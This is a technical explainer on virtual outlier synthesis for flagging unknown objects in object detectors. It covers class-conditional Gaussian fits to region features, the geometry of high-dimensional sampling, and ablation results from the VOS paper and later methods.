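# Virtual outlier synthesis in object detectors: training on unlikely samples from class-conditional Gaussians

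## How a detector comes to label an unknown object as a known one

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The class names come from a fixed list, and the detector cannot label a boxed object "none of these". In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, on an image of a moose. It had been trained on BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage whose ten classes cover road users, traffic lights and traffic signs. None of these classes fits a moose, but the detector boxed the animal and gave it one of the ten names with high confidence.

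An object is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to a training class. Otherwise, like the moose, it is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unknown. Du and colleagues propose virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which trains a detector so that it can flag boxes around unknown objects. The training uses synthetic examples of the unknown, drawn from a Gaussian model of the known classes. The detector mislabels an unknown object in a late step, and earlier steps determine which objects reach that step.

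### From image to labelled box

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) joined two networks that share their early layers. The shared part, the backbone, is a stack of convolutional layers that turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid with a vector of numbers in each cell. In this version, one step on the grid corresponds to 16 pixels of the rescaled image.

A small region proposal network then slides over the feature map. At each position it starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit a possible object. A 1000 by 600 pixel image has roughly 20,000 anchors. During training, an anchor counts as "object" if its overlap with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, and as "not object" if its overlap with every labelled box is below 0.3. Overlap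 means intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Only objects of the training classes have labelled boxes, so in principle the objectness score should be high only for those classes. But in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) found that the comparable score in the YOLO family of detectors is also high for many unknown objects, so an unknown object such as a moose can pass this stage.

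Many of the proposed boxes cover the same thing, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring one and drops any other that overlaps it by more than 0.7. This is called non-maximum suppression. About 2,000 proposals remain, and at test time Ren and colleagues pass at most the top 300 to the second network.

That second network comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It divides the part of the feature map inside each proposed box into a fixed number of cells, for example a 7 by 7 grid, and keeps the largest value in each cell. A bus that fills the frame and a distant traffic light thus yield arrays of the same size. Fully connected layers turn each array into a single vector, called the region feature, and VOS works on these vectors.

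Two output layers take the region feature as input. The box-regression layer computes four corrections to the box for each class. The classification layer computes one number per class, the logit $f_k$, as a linear function of the region feature, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of training classes and $k=0$ is an extra class for background. The detector discards every box whose class probability falls below a confidence threshold. Practitioners usually pick the threshold that gives the best detection accuracy on known objects, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). A second round of non-maximum suppression, run separately for each class, removes duplicate boxes around the same object.

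### What training leaves open

The classification layer is trained with cross-entropy. For a training region whose correct class is $u$, the loss is $-\log p_u$, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all training regions small. If two detectors give identical outputs on those regions, their losses are equal, even if one gives a moose a "pedestrian" probability of 0.05 and the other gives it 0.95, because no training region contains a moose. What either detector does with a moose is a by-product of how it fitted the pedestrians and trucks. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the VOS work, traces the overconfidence to training under a closed-world assumption, as though the detector will meet only the classes it has already seen.

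The softmax makes cautious predictions on unknown objects less likely because it exponentiates the logits and depends only on the differences between them. With two classes and logits of 3 and 1, the larger probability is 0.88. Ignoring constant terms, doubling the distance from the origin along the same direction in feature space changes the logits to 6 and 2 and raises that probability to 0.98. Confidence therefore grows with distance from the boundary between the classes, even in regions with no training data.

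*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input far enough brings the softmax confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem needs unbounded inputs, and pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to photographs. In a detector, the winning class may also be background, which would be the right answer for an unknown object. The theorem shows that the architecture alone does not prevent high confidence far from the training data, but experiments are needed to find out how detectors classify real unknown objects.

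Experiments show that neural networks can confidently assign known labels to unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Dhamija and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and ran it on images containing objects outside those classes, including an elephant. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. In an example from *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022), the same kind of detector labels a zebra as a horse.

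The background class is meant to absorb whatever is not a known object, but it only partly prevents these errors, in part because of how its training examples are chosen. Girshick labels a proposal as background when its largest overlap with a labelled box lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Such regions lie beside known objects or cut across them, so the network learns from them what the edge of a car looks like, for example. Some training images also contain unlabelled objects of other classes, and *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that the detector explicitly learns these as background. But this covers only the kinds of object that appear in the training images. The number of possible classes is unlimited, and Dhamija and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect a network to reject objects that no one sampled for training.

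Detectors mostly don't use the background probability. They compare each class probability with the threshold separately and never check whether background scored higher. This is because background can score higher than the correct class even on objects of known classes, so always choosing the label with the highest probability would miss those objects.

### The task, stated for a single box

VOS leaves the proposal and labelling steps in place and adds a judgement about each resulting box. Given a test image $\mathbf{x}^*$ and a box $\mathbf{b}^*$ that the detector has predicted in it, the task is to estimate

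$$p(g \mid \mathbf{x}^*, \mathbf{b}^*),$$

where $g=1$ if the object in the box belongs to one of the $K$ training classes and $g=0$ if it does not. A threshold $\gamma$ turns the estimate into a decision: the system accepts the box as known if the score is at least $\gamma$ and flags it as unknown otherwise. This threshold is separate from the confidence threshold, which has already done its work by the time the question arises.

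Most earlier research classified whole images as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A road scene can contain both a parked car, which is in-distribution, and a moose, which is not, so a single label for the image would be wrong about one of them.

The task is also narrower than finding unknown objects, because an unknown object that gets no box is never judged. Du and colleagues state explicitly that they aim to make the detector's boxes trustworthy. Finding the unknown objects themselves is called open-set object detection. It is harder to define, because an image contains many things outside the class list, from door handles to clouds, and someone must decide which of them count. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) works with unknown members of a stated super-class, such as animals or vehicles.

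### FPR95, AUROC and mAP

Two of the usual measures assess how well a detector tells boxes on known objects from boxes on unknown ones. One of them, FPR95, is the share of detections on unknown objects that pass when the score threshold $\gamma$ is set to accept 95% of the detections on known objects, so lower is better. For example, if a detector returns 100 boxes on known objects and 40 on unknown ones, $\gamma$ is set so that 95 of the 100 pass. If 18 of the 40 unknown boxes also score above $\gamma$, FPR95 is 18/40, or 45%.

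AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID detection scores as more in-distribution than a randomly chosen OOD detection. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A method may have a high AUROC because it ranks most pairs correctly, yet still do badly on FPR95, which is measured at a strict operating point.

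Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector does its original job. For each class, one ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and moves down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). The area under that curve is the average precision of the class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Papers on unknown objects report mAP to show that the new training has not damaged ordinary detection. It cannot replace the other two metrics, because standard test sets penalise false boxes but, as Dhamija and colleagues note, do not distinguish a false box on an unknown object from one on a patch of background texture.

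### Training classes and sources of unknowns

Du and colleagues train on two datasets separately. PASCAL VOC supplies 16,551 images for training and 4,952 for testing on known objects. BDD100K is larger and more uniform in subject. Yu, Chen and colleagues (*BDD100K*, 2018) assembled it from 100,000 driving videos in varied places and weather. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), the clips last about 40 seconds each and come from regions that include New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The VOS experiments use 69,853 BDD100K images for training and 10,000 for testing.

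| Training set | Known classes |
|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20) | person; animals: sheep, horse, dog, cow, cat, bird; vehicles: airplane, train, bus, car, motorbike, bicycle, boat; household things: sofa, chair, dining table, TV, bottle, potted plant |
| BDD100K (10) | pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light, traffic sign |

The unknown objects come from two other image datasets, COCO and OpenImages. The VOC detector is tested on 930 COCO images and the BDD100K detector on 1,880. Each is also tested on 1,761 images from OpenImages. Du and colleagues inspected these images by hand to exclude any that showed a training class. If none remain, every box a detector draws in these images is a mistake, and scoring needs no further labels.

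The class lists make the two settings quite different. VOC has six animal classes, so a zebra or a bear resembles a known class. BDD100K has no animal classes, and most objects in household photographs are unlike any of its classes.

### Earlier approaches

The simplest score for detecting unknown inputs is the largest softmax probability, which the network already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it because it tends to be lower on unknown inputs than on known ones, even when both values are high. It is a post-hoc score, meaning it needs no retraining. The energy score, which VOS builds on, is also post-hoc and is computed from all the logits.

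*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) models each class as a Gaussian over the features a network computes before its logits. It scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, a distance scaled by the fitted covariance.

Other researchers changed the training. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers on a large auxiliary set of real outlier images and pushed the output on those images towards equal probability for every class. This method, called outlier exposure, lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the known data. The paper defines FPR95 the other way round, as the share of known images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the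 outliers.

Collecting real outliers takes effort, and someone must check that none of them belong to a known class. Lee, Lee and colleagues generated outliers with a GAN instead in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017). A GAN is a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained theirs to produce images at the sparse edge of the known data, because in a two-dimensional trial, 100 outliers drawn close to the known classes had reduced overconfidence far more than 100 spread over the whole space.

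Like the GAN approach, VOS uses outliers near the edge of the known classes, but it generates them as feature vectors instead of images. A GAN must produce a whole image and is difficult to train. A detector's classification layer receives only a region feature, so an outlier for that layer can be a vector without a corresponding image, provided there is some model of where the known classes lie.

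## Fitting a Gaussian to each class of region features

To model where the known classes lie, Du and colleagues assume that the region features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions:

$$p(h \mid y=k)=\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma),\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

Here $h$ is the region feature of an object and $y$ is its class. The mean $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far, and in which directions, features scatter around that centre. All known classes share one $\Sigma$, known as a tied covariance, so their Gaussians have the same size and shape and differ only in their means. The background class has no Gaussian.

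### One mean per class, one covariance for all

Both estimates are ordinary averages. With $N_k$ objects in class $k$ and $N$ objects overall,

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\hat\mu_k)(h_i-\hat\mu_k)^\top$$

The second formula subtracts the class mean from each feature and pools the differences over all classes. A diagonal entry of $\hat\Sigma$ is the variance of one coordinate, and an off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together.

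A tied covariance suits the form of the detector's classification layer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ given $h$ is proportional to the density of the class at $h$ times its frequency $\pi_k$. The logarithm of that product is

$$h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k-\tfrac12\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k-\tfrac12\,h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{const}$$

The term that is quadratic in $h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a function linear in $h$, like the logits of the classification layer. But a linear layer can also classify well on features that are far from Gaussian, so good accuracy is not evidence that the features are Gaussian.

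There is also a practical reason to use a tied covariance, shared by all classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that in image classification, most classes have too few examples to estimate a separate covariance for each. VOS has the same problem, because region features have 1,024 coordinates and it stores at most 1,000 features per class. A covariance matrix built from 1,000 vectors has rank at most 999, so it would lack the inverse that the Gaussian density requires. The tied covariance remains common in this field, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on it for image classifiers.

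### Queues of recent features

The network's weights change at every training step, so a feature computed a few thousand steps ago no longer matches what it would compute for the same object now. Recomputing every feature after each step would take a full pass over the dataset. Du and colleagues instead keep a queue of recent features for each class. Each iteration adds the current objects' features and removes the same number of old ones. The queues hold 1,000 features per class for VOC and 300 for BDD100K, where some classes have few boxes. According to the instructions published with their code, users set the queue size by hand, along with the iteration at which outlier training starts.

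pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, a library version of the official code for image classification, contains the steps in order. It first fills the queues and fits nothing until every class has a full one. After that, each new feature displaces the oldest feature of its class. The code then centres each queue on its own mean, pools the results into one covariance matrix and adds 0.0001 to every diagonal entry. The addition keeps the matrix invertible even if some coordinate is zero for every stored feature.

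All queues have the same length, so every class contributes equally to the covariance. If the covariance were computed over the whole training set, a common class such as car would dominate it. With equal queues, however, fitting has to wait for rare classes to fill theirs, which is a reason to keep the queues short on BDD100K.

Du and colleagues chose the queue size by training on VOC with seven sizes. They compared these using VOC validation images with added speckle noise as the unknowns, so the real test unknowns did not influence the choice.

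| Features per class | Features in total | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 68.42 | 77.04 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 59.77 | 79.96 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 57.80 | 80.20 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 66.85 | 77.68 |
| 600 | 12,000 | 57.32 | 81.99 |
| 800 | 16,000 | 51.43 | 82.26 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 54.69 | 83.41 |

They conclude that longer queues help because the estimates become more precise. The table supports this only weakly. A queue of 400 does worse than a queue of 100 on both metrics, and a queue of 800 has the lowest FPR95. The noisy images also show degraded known objects, so the test differs from the one VOS is meant for. Ordinary detection hardly changes, as mAP stays between 48.5 and 48.9.

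In the top row, subtracting 20 class means from 1,000 features leaves at most 980 independent directions in a 1,024-dimensional space, so the raw covariance matrix has no inverse. Training must have used some correction, such as adding a constant to the diagonal. The detector still reached an AUROC of 77.04, but without a figure for a plain detector on the same images, it is unclear whether such a crude fit helped.

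The queues also help little until the network has learned to separate the classes. VOS therefore adds its uncertainty loss only after two thirds of the training, at iteration 12,000 of 18,000 for VOC. On the same noisy images, starting at iteration 2,000 instead lowered AUROC from 83.41 to 78.55, while starting at 10,000, 14,000 or 16,000 kept it within about two points of the 12,000 result.

### Half a million entries from a few thousand vectors

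A covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions is symmetric, so it has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 free entries. For BDD100K, ten queues of 300 hold at most 3,000 vectors, which contain about 3.07 million numbers, or fewer than six per free entry. VOC's 20,000 vectors provide about 39 per free entry.

The class means are easier to estimate. If the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance between a mean estimated from 300 vectors and the true mean is about 1,024/300, or 3.4. A typical feature lies at a squared distance of about 1,024 from its class mean, so this error hardly matters.

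The error in the covariance is much larger. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances along the principal axes of the estimated matrix would range from about 0.17 to 2.5 with BDD100K's 3,000 vectors, and from about 0.6 to 1.5 with VOC's 20,000. These ranges come from the Marchenko–Pastur law in random matrix theory. The average variance would still be close to 1, so the fitted Gaussian would have the right overall size, but chance alone would make it too narrow in some directions and too wide in others. The distortion is probably worse for the real vectors, which carry less information than independent ones would because objects in the same image tend to look alike. Adding 0.0001 to the diagonal does little to correct this unless the variances are tiny.

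Wu (2023), in *Discriminating Known From Unknown Objects via Structure Enhanced Recurrent Variational AutoEncoder*, criticizes VOS for needing many objects in every category to estimate the distribution. Pooling the covariance across classes eases this problem, since the estimate used for a rare class also draws on data from the other classes, but the pooled covariance may be wrong for that class.

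### Which layer to model

Du and colleagues also tried fitting the Gaussians one layer before the region feature. That layer has 1,024 coordinates too, so the covariance is no easier to estimate. With COCO unknowns, using the earlier layer raised FPR95 from 44.27 to 49.66 on BDD100K and from 47.53 to 50.24 on VOC. AUROC fell by less than one point on both datasets, and mAP fell by 0.7 points on BDD100K and 0.3 on VOC.

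Over three runs of the standard version, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on BDD100K and 2.9 on VOC. Only the BDD100K difference in FPR95 clearly exceeds that variation. Du and colleagues attribute the last layer's advantage to features that separate the classes better. This is plausible because the classification layer has to separate the classes using a linear function of these features.

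### Are the features Gaussian?

Du and colleagues support the assumption with a UMAP plot of the features of ten VOC classes. UMAP places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Such a plot can show that classes form separate clusters, but it does not preserve the shape or density of a cluster. Lopsided or heavy-tailed clusters, or classes with very different covariances, could therefore produce much the same picture.

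In standard versions of Faster R-CNN, a Gaussian cannot fit the region features exactly. A ReLU follows the last fully connected layer before the outputs, so no coordinate of a region feature is negative, but a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined how much such departures matter for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One check uses the length of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, samples from a Gaussian all have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, almost every sample has a length between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein fitted class means and a tied covariance to the features of the network SwinV2-B, which also have 1,024 coordinates, and drew samples from the fit. The real features varied in length far more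 than the samples did, both within and between classes.

Müller and Hein also measured how far the variances of single classes deviate from the shared covariance. The deviation score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B but only 0.05 for a vision transformer with a different training recipe, whose feature lengths were roughly what a Gaussian predicts. The Mahalanobis score worked much better on this second network. On one set of unknown images, its FPR95 was 31.3%, against 58.2% for SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier. Rescaling all of SwinV2-B's features to length 1 before fitting lowered its FPR95 to 31.3% as well. The quality of the Gaussian fit therefore depends on the network, and a Gaussian could fit a detector's region features well or poorly.

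### Mahalanobis distance as a score

For detectors there is indirect evidence. Du and colleagues included the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues among their baselines. In the notation above, the score is

$$\min_k\,(h-\hat\mu_k)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_k)$$

If region features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, and unknown objects lay outside the class clouds, this score should work well.

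The Mahalanobis score fails on the VOC detector with COCO unknowns, with an FPR95 of 96.46 and an AUROC of 59.25. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95, so at this threshold the Mahalanobis score is no better than chance. The results with OpenImages unknowns are nearly the same. On BDD100K with COCO unknowns, however, the score reaches an FPR95 of 57.66 and an AUROC of 84.92.

The fitted distance fails on VOC even though the region features distinguish known from unknown objects to a useful degree. The energy score, which uses the same features from the same detector, reaches an FPR95 of 56.89 and an AUROC of 83.69.

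The results may differ between the datasets because VOC's unknowns resemble its known classes more. Montoya and colleagues compared the image collections using CLIP, a network that maps images to vectors, and found BDD100K farther from its unknowns than VOC is from its own. But closeness alone cannot explain a gap of almost 40 points in FPR95, because the energy score does about as well on VOC as on BDD100K, where its FPR95 is 60.06. A shared covariance may also fit VOC's mixture of animals, vehicles and furniture worse than it fits BDD100K's road users and signs. Testing that would require class-by-class measurements like those of Müller and Hein on region features.

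The baseline is also weaker than the method Lee and colleagues proposed, which uses gradients to alter the input image slightly before scoring it. Du and colleagues turned this step off because cropping regions prevents gradients from reaching the image.

### What this means for making training samples

VOS can use the same kind of Gaussian even when the Mahalanobis score performs poorly, because it uses the Gaussians only to draw unlikely points during training. At test time it computes no Mahalanobis distance, and the uncertainty head scores each box by its energy. The fitted Gaussians therefore need to produce points near the edge of the known classes, but they don't need to rank real unknown objects correctly. On VOC with COCO unknowns, where the Mahalanobis score fails, VOS reaches an AUROC of 88.70, five points above the energy score on a plain detector.

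An AUROC of 59.25 for the Mahalanobis distance means that many COCO unknowns are about as close to a class mean, under this distance, as known VOC objects are. Virtual outliers come from the far tail of the distribution, so they probably don't resemble these unknowns closely. If they help, they do so by changing how the detector treats the space around the known classes more generally. This inference is uncertain because the Mahalanobis results come from a detector trained without virtual outliers. VOS refits its Gaussians during training while its loss changes the features, so the fit may improve or worsen.

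A bad fit can also do harm. If the estimated Gaussian is too wide, outliers land far from any real object and are too easy to recognise, while if it is too narrow, they land among real features and the detector learns to reject known objects. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, outliers made of plain Gaussian noise, with no fit to the classes, gave an AUROC of 85.98 on VOC with COCO unknowns. Fitting the classes added about 2.7 points, and the noise alone achieved a little under half of the total gain over the energy score.

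Other researchers have tried to avoid the mismatch. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, train the detector to produce logits with a clear class structure and model each class as a mixture of several Gaussians. They flag a detection as unknown if it is improbable under all the mixtures, so their test-time score depends directly on how well the mixtures fit. *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) generates virtual outliers without assuming that each class is Gaussian, and on image classification its FPR95 is 13.40 points lower than that of VOS. Because this comparison is between two complete methods, it does not establish how much of the difference is due to the Gaussian assumption.

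## Sampling virtual outliers from the unlikely region

VOS draws virtual outliers from the Gaussians it has fitted to the known classes and keeps only improbable draws. Du and colleagues define the virtual outliers of class $k$ with a likelihood threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{V}_k=\left\{v:\ \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\,e^{-\frac12 d_k(v)^2}<\epsilon\right\},\qquad v\sim\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k,\hat\Sigma)$$

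$m$ is the number of coordinates in a region feature (1,024 for these detectors), and $d_k(v)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from $v$ to the class mean. The rest of the formula is the same for all $v$, so the likelihood depends only on this distance. The unlikely region is therefore all the space outside an ellipsoid centered on the class mean.

### Drawing 10,000 vectors and keeping one

A numerical value for $\epsilon$ is hard to choose. In 1,024 dimensions, a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction has a peak density of about $10^{-409}$, which is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. The density also changes by many orders of magnitude when training changes the scale of the features. Du and colleagues therefore set the threshold by rank. For each class they draw 10,000 vectors and keep the $t$ least likely, with $t=1$ in their main experiments.

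Once the queues are full, the code in pytorch-ood repeats this at every training step, refitting the Gaussians and drawing a new pool. With VOC's 20 classes, each step draws 200,000 vectors and keeps 20. The code compares logarithms of densities, which avoids the tiny numbers, and passes the remaining vectors through the classification layer to obtain logits, as it does for real features. The loss then trains the uncertainty head to distinguish these vectors from real objects. The procedure doesn't check whether an outlier of one class is likely under another.

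### How far out the least likely draw lies

Du and colleagues illustrate their idea with three classes that form separate clouds in a plane. An ordinary softmax classifier is confident across large areas that contain no data, but after training with virtual outliers, it is confident only near the clouds. A reader might naturally picture the outliers as a ring around each cloud, separated from the data by empty space.

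The VOS paper does not work out whether this holds for 1,024-dimensional features, but the answer follows from the Gaussian model. One can write any draw as $v=\hat\mu_k+\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z$, where $z$ consists of $m$ independent standard normal numbers. Substituting this into the Mahalanobis distance gives

$$d_k(v)^2=z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_m^2$$

This sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $m$ and variance $2m$. The distribution depends only on the number of dimensions, not on the class or its mean and covariance. The least likely of 10,000 draws lies roughly at the distance that one draw in 10,000 exceeds.

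| Dimensions | Median distance | Least likely of 10,000 draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 4.29 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 5.96 | 1.95 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.08 |

In two dimensions, the outlier is more than three and a half times as far from the class mean as a typical sample. In the detector's feature space, it is only 8% farther, so the two-dimensional picture is misleading in showing a wide gap between the class and its outliers.

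The reason is that high-dimensional Gaussian samples lie at nearly the same distance from the mean, which Müller and Hein used in their check. A table in *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on Bayesian computation, shows that this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.71 in both 10 and 1,000 dimensions. The least likely of 10,000 draws is about 3.7 standard deviations beyond the typical distance, which in 1,000 dimensions adds only about 2.6 to a distance of 32.

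In this setting, a virtual outlier can be far less likely than a typical draw without being much farther from the mean. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains that the density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highest at the mean, but almost all draws lie in a thin shell far from it. In 1,024 dimensions, the virtual outlier is only 8% farther from the mean than the median draw, but its likelihood is more than $10^{38}$ times lower. In two dimensions, the likelihoods differ by a factor of only 5,000.

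A larger pool would change little. The least likely of a million draws would lie about 35.4 from the class mean instead of 34.7. Because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost perpendicular, two ordinary draws from one class are typically about 45.3 apart, and an ordinary draw and a virtual outlier are about 47.2 apart, which is only 4% more.

### What "near the boundary" can still mean

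Du and colleagues write that a sufficiently small $\epsilon$ places the outliers near the class boundary. Their evidence is a UMAP plot in which outliers for the class "person" lie at the edge of the cluster of real persons. Under the Gaussian model, the claim is true in one sense, because the outlier lies just outside the thin shell that contains nearly all draws from its class, farther out than about 99.99% of them.

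An outlier for "person" is hardly more likely to lie towards "dog" than an ordinary draw for "person" is, so it is not necessarily near the border between the two classes. Its direction from the class mean is random when distances are scaled by the fitted covariance, and the extra distance is spread over all 1,024 dimensions. In any one direction, such as towards another class, its typical displacement is 1.08 standard deviations, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw.

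The logits are linear functions of the region feature, so on VOC they depend on about 20 of its 1,024 directions. Along those directions, virtual outliers scatter only 8% more widely around the class mean than ordinary draws. If real features followed the fitted Gaussians exactly, real objects and virtual outliers would have nearly the same logits, and no score computed from the logits could separate them well.

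VOS does improve detection, so its benefit probably depends on how real features depart from the model. The tied covariance is one possible source of this mismatch. A class whose objects have very similar features still gets outliers with the average scatter of all classes, and these can lie well outside its cluster. In a class with unusually varied features, many real objects may lie farther out than the outliers.

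How much feature lengths vary also affects whether the outliers are unusual. The stored vectors' average squared distance from their own class means is 1,024 whatever their distribution, because the covariance comes from those same vectors. (The small addition to the diagonal lowers this slightly.) The spread around that average does depend on the distribution. For a Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 45, so the outlier, at about 1,200, is nearly four standard deviations above the average. But Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in some image classifiers vary far more than a Gaussian predicts. If the standard deviation for region features were 200, for instance, the outlier would lie well within the range of real objects.

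On BDD100K, errors in the fitted covariance make known objects even harder to distinguish from virtual outliers. The fit is too narrow in some directions, which inflates the measured distance of any object that was not part of the fit. Even if features were Gaussian and independent, a new object from a known class would have an average squared distance of about 1,570 under a covariance fitted to 3,000 vectors, or a distance of 39.6. A typical new pedestrian would then be less likely under the fitted density than a virtual outlier, although the outlier would still be about 8% farther out than the pedestrian when measured with the true covariance. With VOC's 20,000 vectors the effect is small, and a new object lies at about 32.9.

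### Choosing the distance directly

Other methods set the distance of their outliers explicitly. *VMF-GOS* (2026) rescales features to length 1 and models their directions. It uses the chi-squared law to place outliers between two and three standard deviations above the mean squared distance. In 1,024 dimensions, this band would span distances of about 33.4 to 34.0, slightly shorter than those of VOS's outliers. Sampling directly from the band avoids discarding 9,999 of every 10,000 draws, as VOS does.

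Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, measure how far held-out real features lie from their class means. They place outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances, so the scale comes from data instead of from the Gaussian law. They move each outlier away from the class mean along directions in which the real features vary little. Such an outlier can have nearly the same Mahalanobis distance as one from VOS but lie in a very different place, because it is displaced only along those few directions.

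Their UMAP plot shows the VOS outliers around the edges of clusters, including the space between neighbouring classes. Their image classifier has 128 features, so its Gaussian outliers lie about 24% farther out than typical draws and should be easier to distinguish from them than a detector's outliers would be. Neither this plot nor the UMAP plot by Du and colleagues can show how far the outliers are from real features.

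Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise earlier methods, including VOS, for producing outliers with too little diversity, and argue that these methods either assume too much about the known data or sample only near decision boundaries. The calculation supports part of this criticism for VOS. In 1,024 dimensions, about nine in ten virtual outliers lie between 34.4 and 35.2 from the class mean, so the uncertainty head gets few outlier examples at other distances. However, the outliers' directions from the mean vary as much as the Gaussian allows, and few outliers should lie close to a decision boundary.

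### Keeping more than one draw

Du and colleagues tested how many draws to keep per class by training on VOC with eight values of $t$. The unknowns were again the speckle-noised VOC images that stand in for real unknown objects. Du gives the full results:

| Draws kept per class ($t$) | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.69 | 83.41 | 48.7 |
| 2 | 57.96 | 82.31 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 62.39 | 82.20 | 48.3 |
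| 4 | 69.72 | 80.86 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 57.57 | 78.66 | 48.7 |
| 6 | 74.03 | 78.06 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 60.12 | 79.53 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 76.25 | 74.33 | 47.2 |

Keeping a single draw gives the best FPR95 and AUROC. AUROC falls fairly steadily as $t$ grows, but FPR95 does not rise steadily. It drops by 12 points between $t=4$ and $t=5$ and by 14 points between $t=6$ and $t=8$. These drops far exceed the run-to-run variation of about 3 points with COCO unknowns, so FPR95 on the noisy images is too erratic to rank neighbouring values of $t$.

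The table is weak evidence that less extreme outliers work worse, because a larger $t$ hardly changes how extreme the outliers are. The tenth least likely of 10,000 draws lies at a distance of about 34.2, compared with 34.7 for the least likely. The number of outliers changes far more, from 20 per step to 200 on VOC. In pytorch-ood, real and virtual features enter one joint loss, so ten times as many outliers also carry more weight in it. If the detector's training code does the same, the decline in AUROC may come from this change in balance. Du and colleagues found that such changes can have a large effect. Raising the weight of the whole uncertainty loss from 0.1 to 0.5 cut AUROC on the same images from 83.41 to 57.46.

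### Other sources of outliers

Du and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian draws with outliers from other sources. They trained all the detectors on VOC and tested them with COCO unknowns, so these results, unlike those for $t$, involve real unknown objects.

| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely draws from fitted Gaussians (VOS) | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 85.98 | 48.5 |
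| Images from a GAN | 83.67 | 48.5 |
| Proposals with high background probability | 77.26 | 48.5 |
| Real features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 | 48.7 |
| Real features plus trained noise | 66.67 | 48.6 |
| Random background proposals | 66.03 | 48.5 |
| Blends of real objects, mixing parameter 1 | 63.99 | 46.9 |
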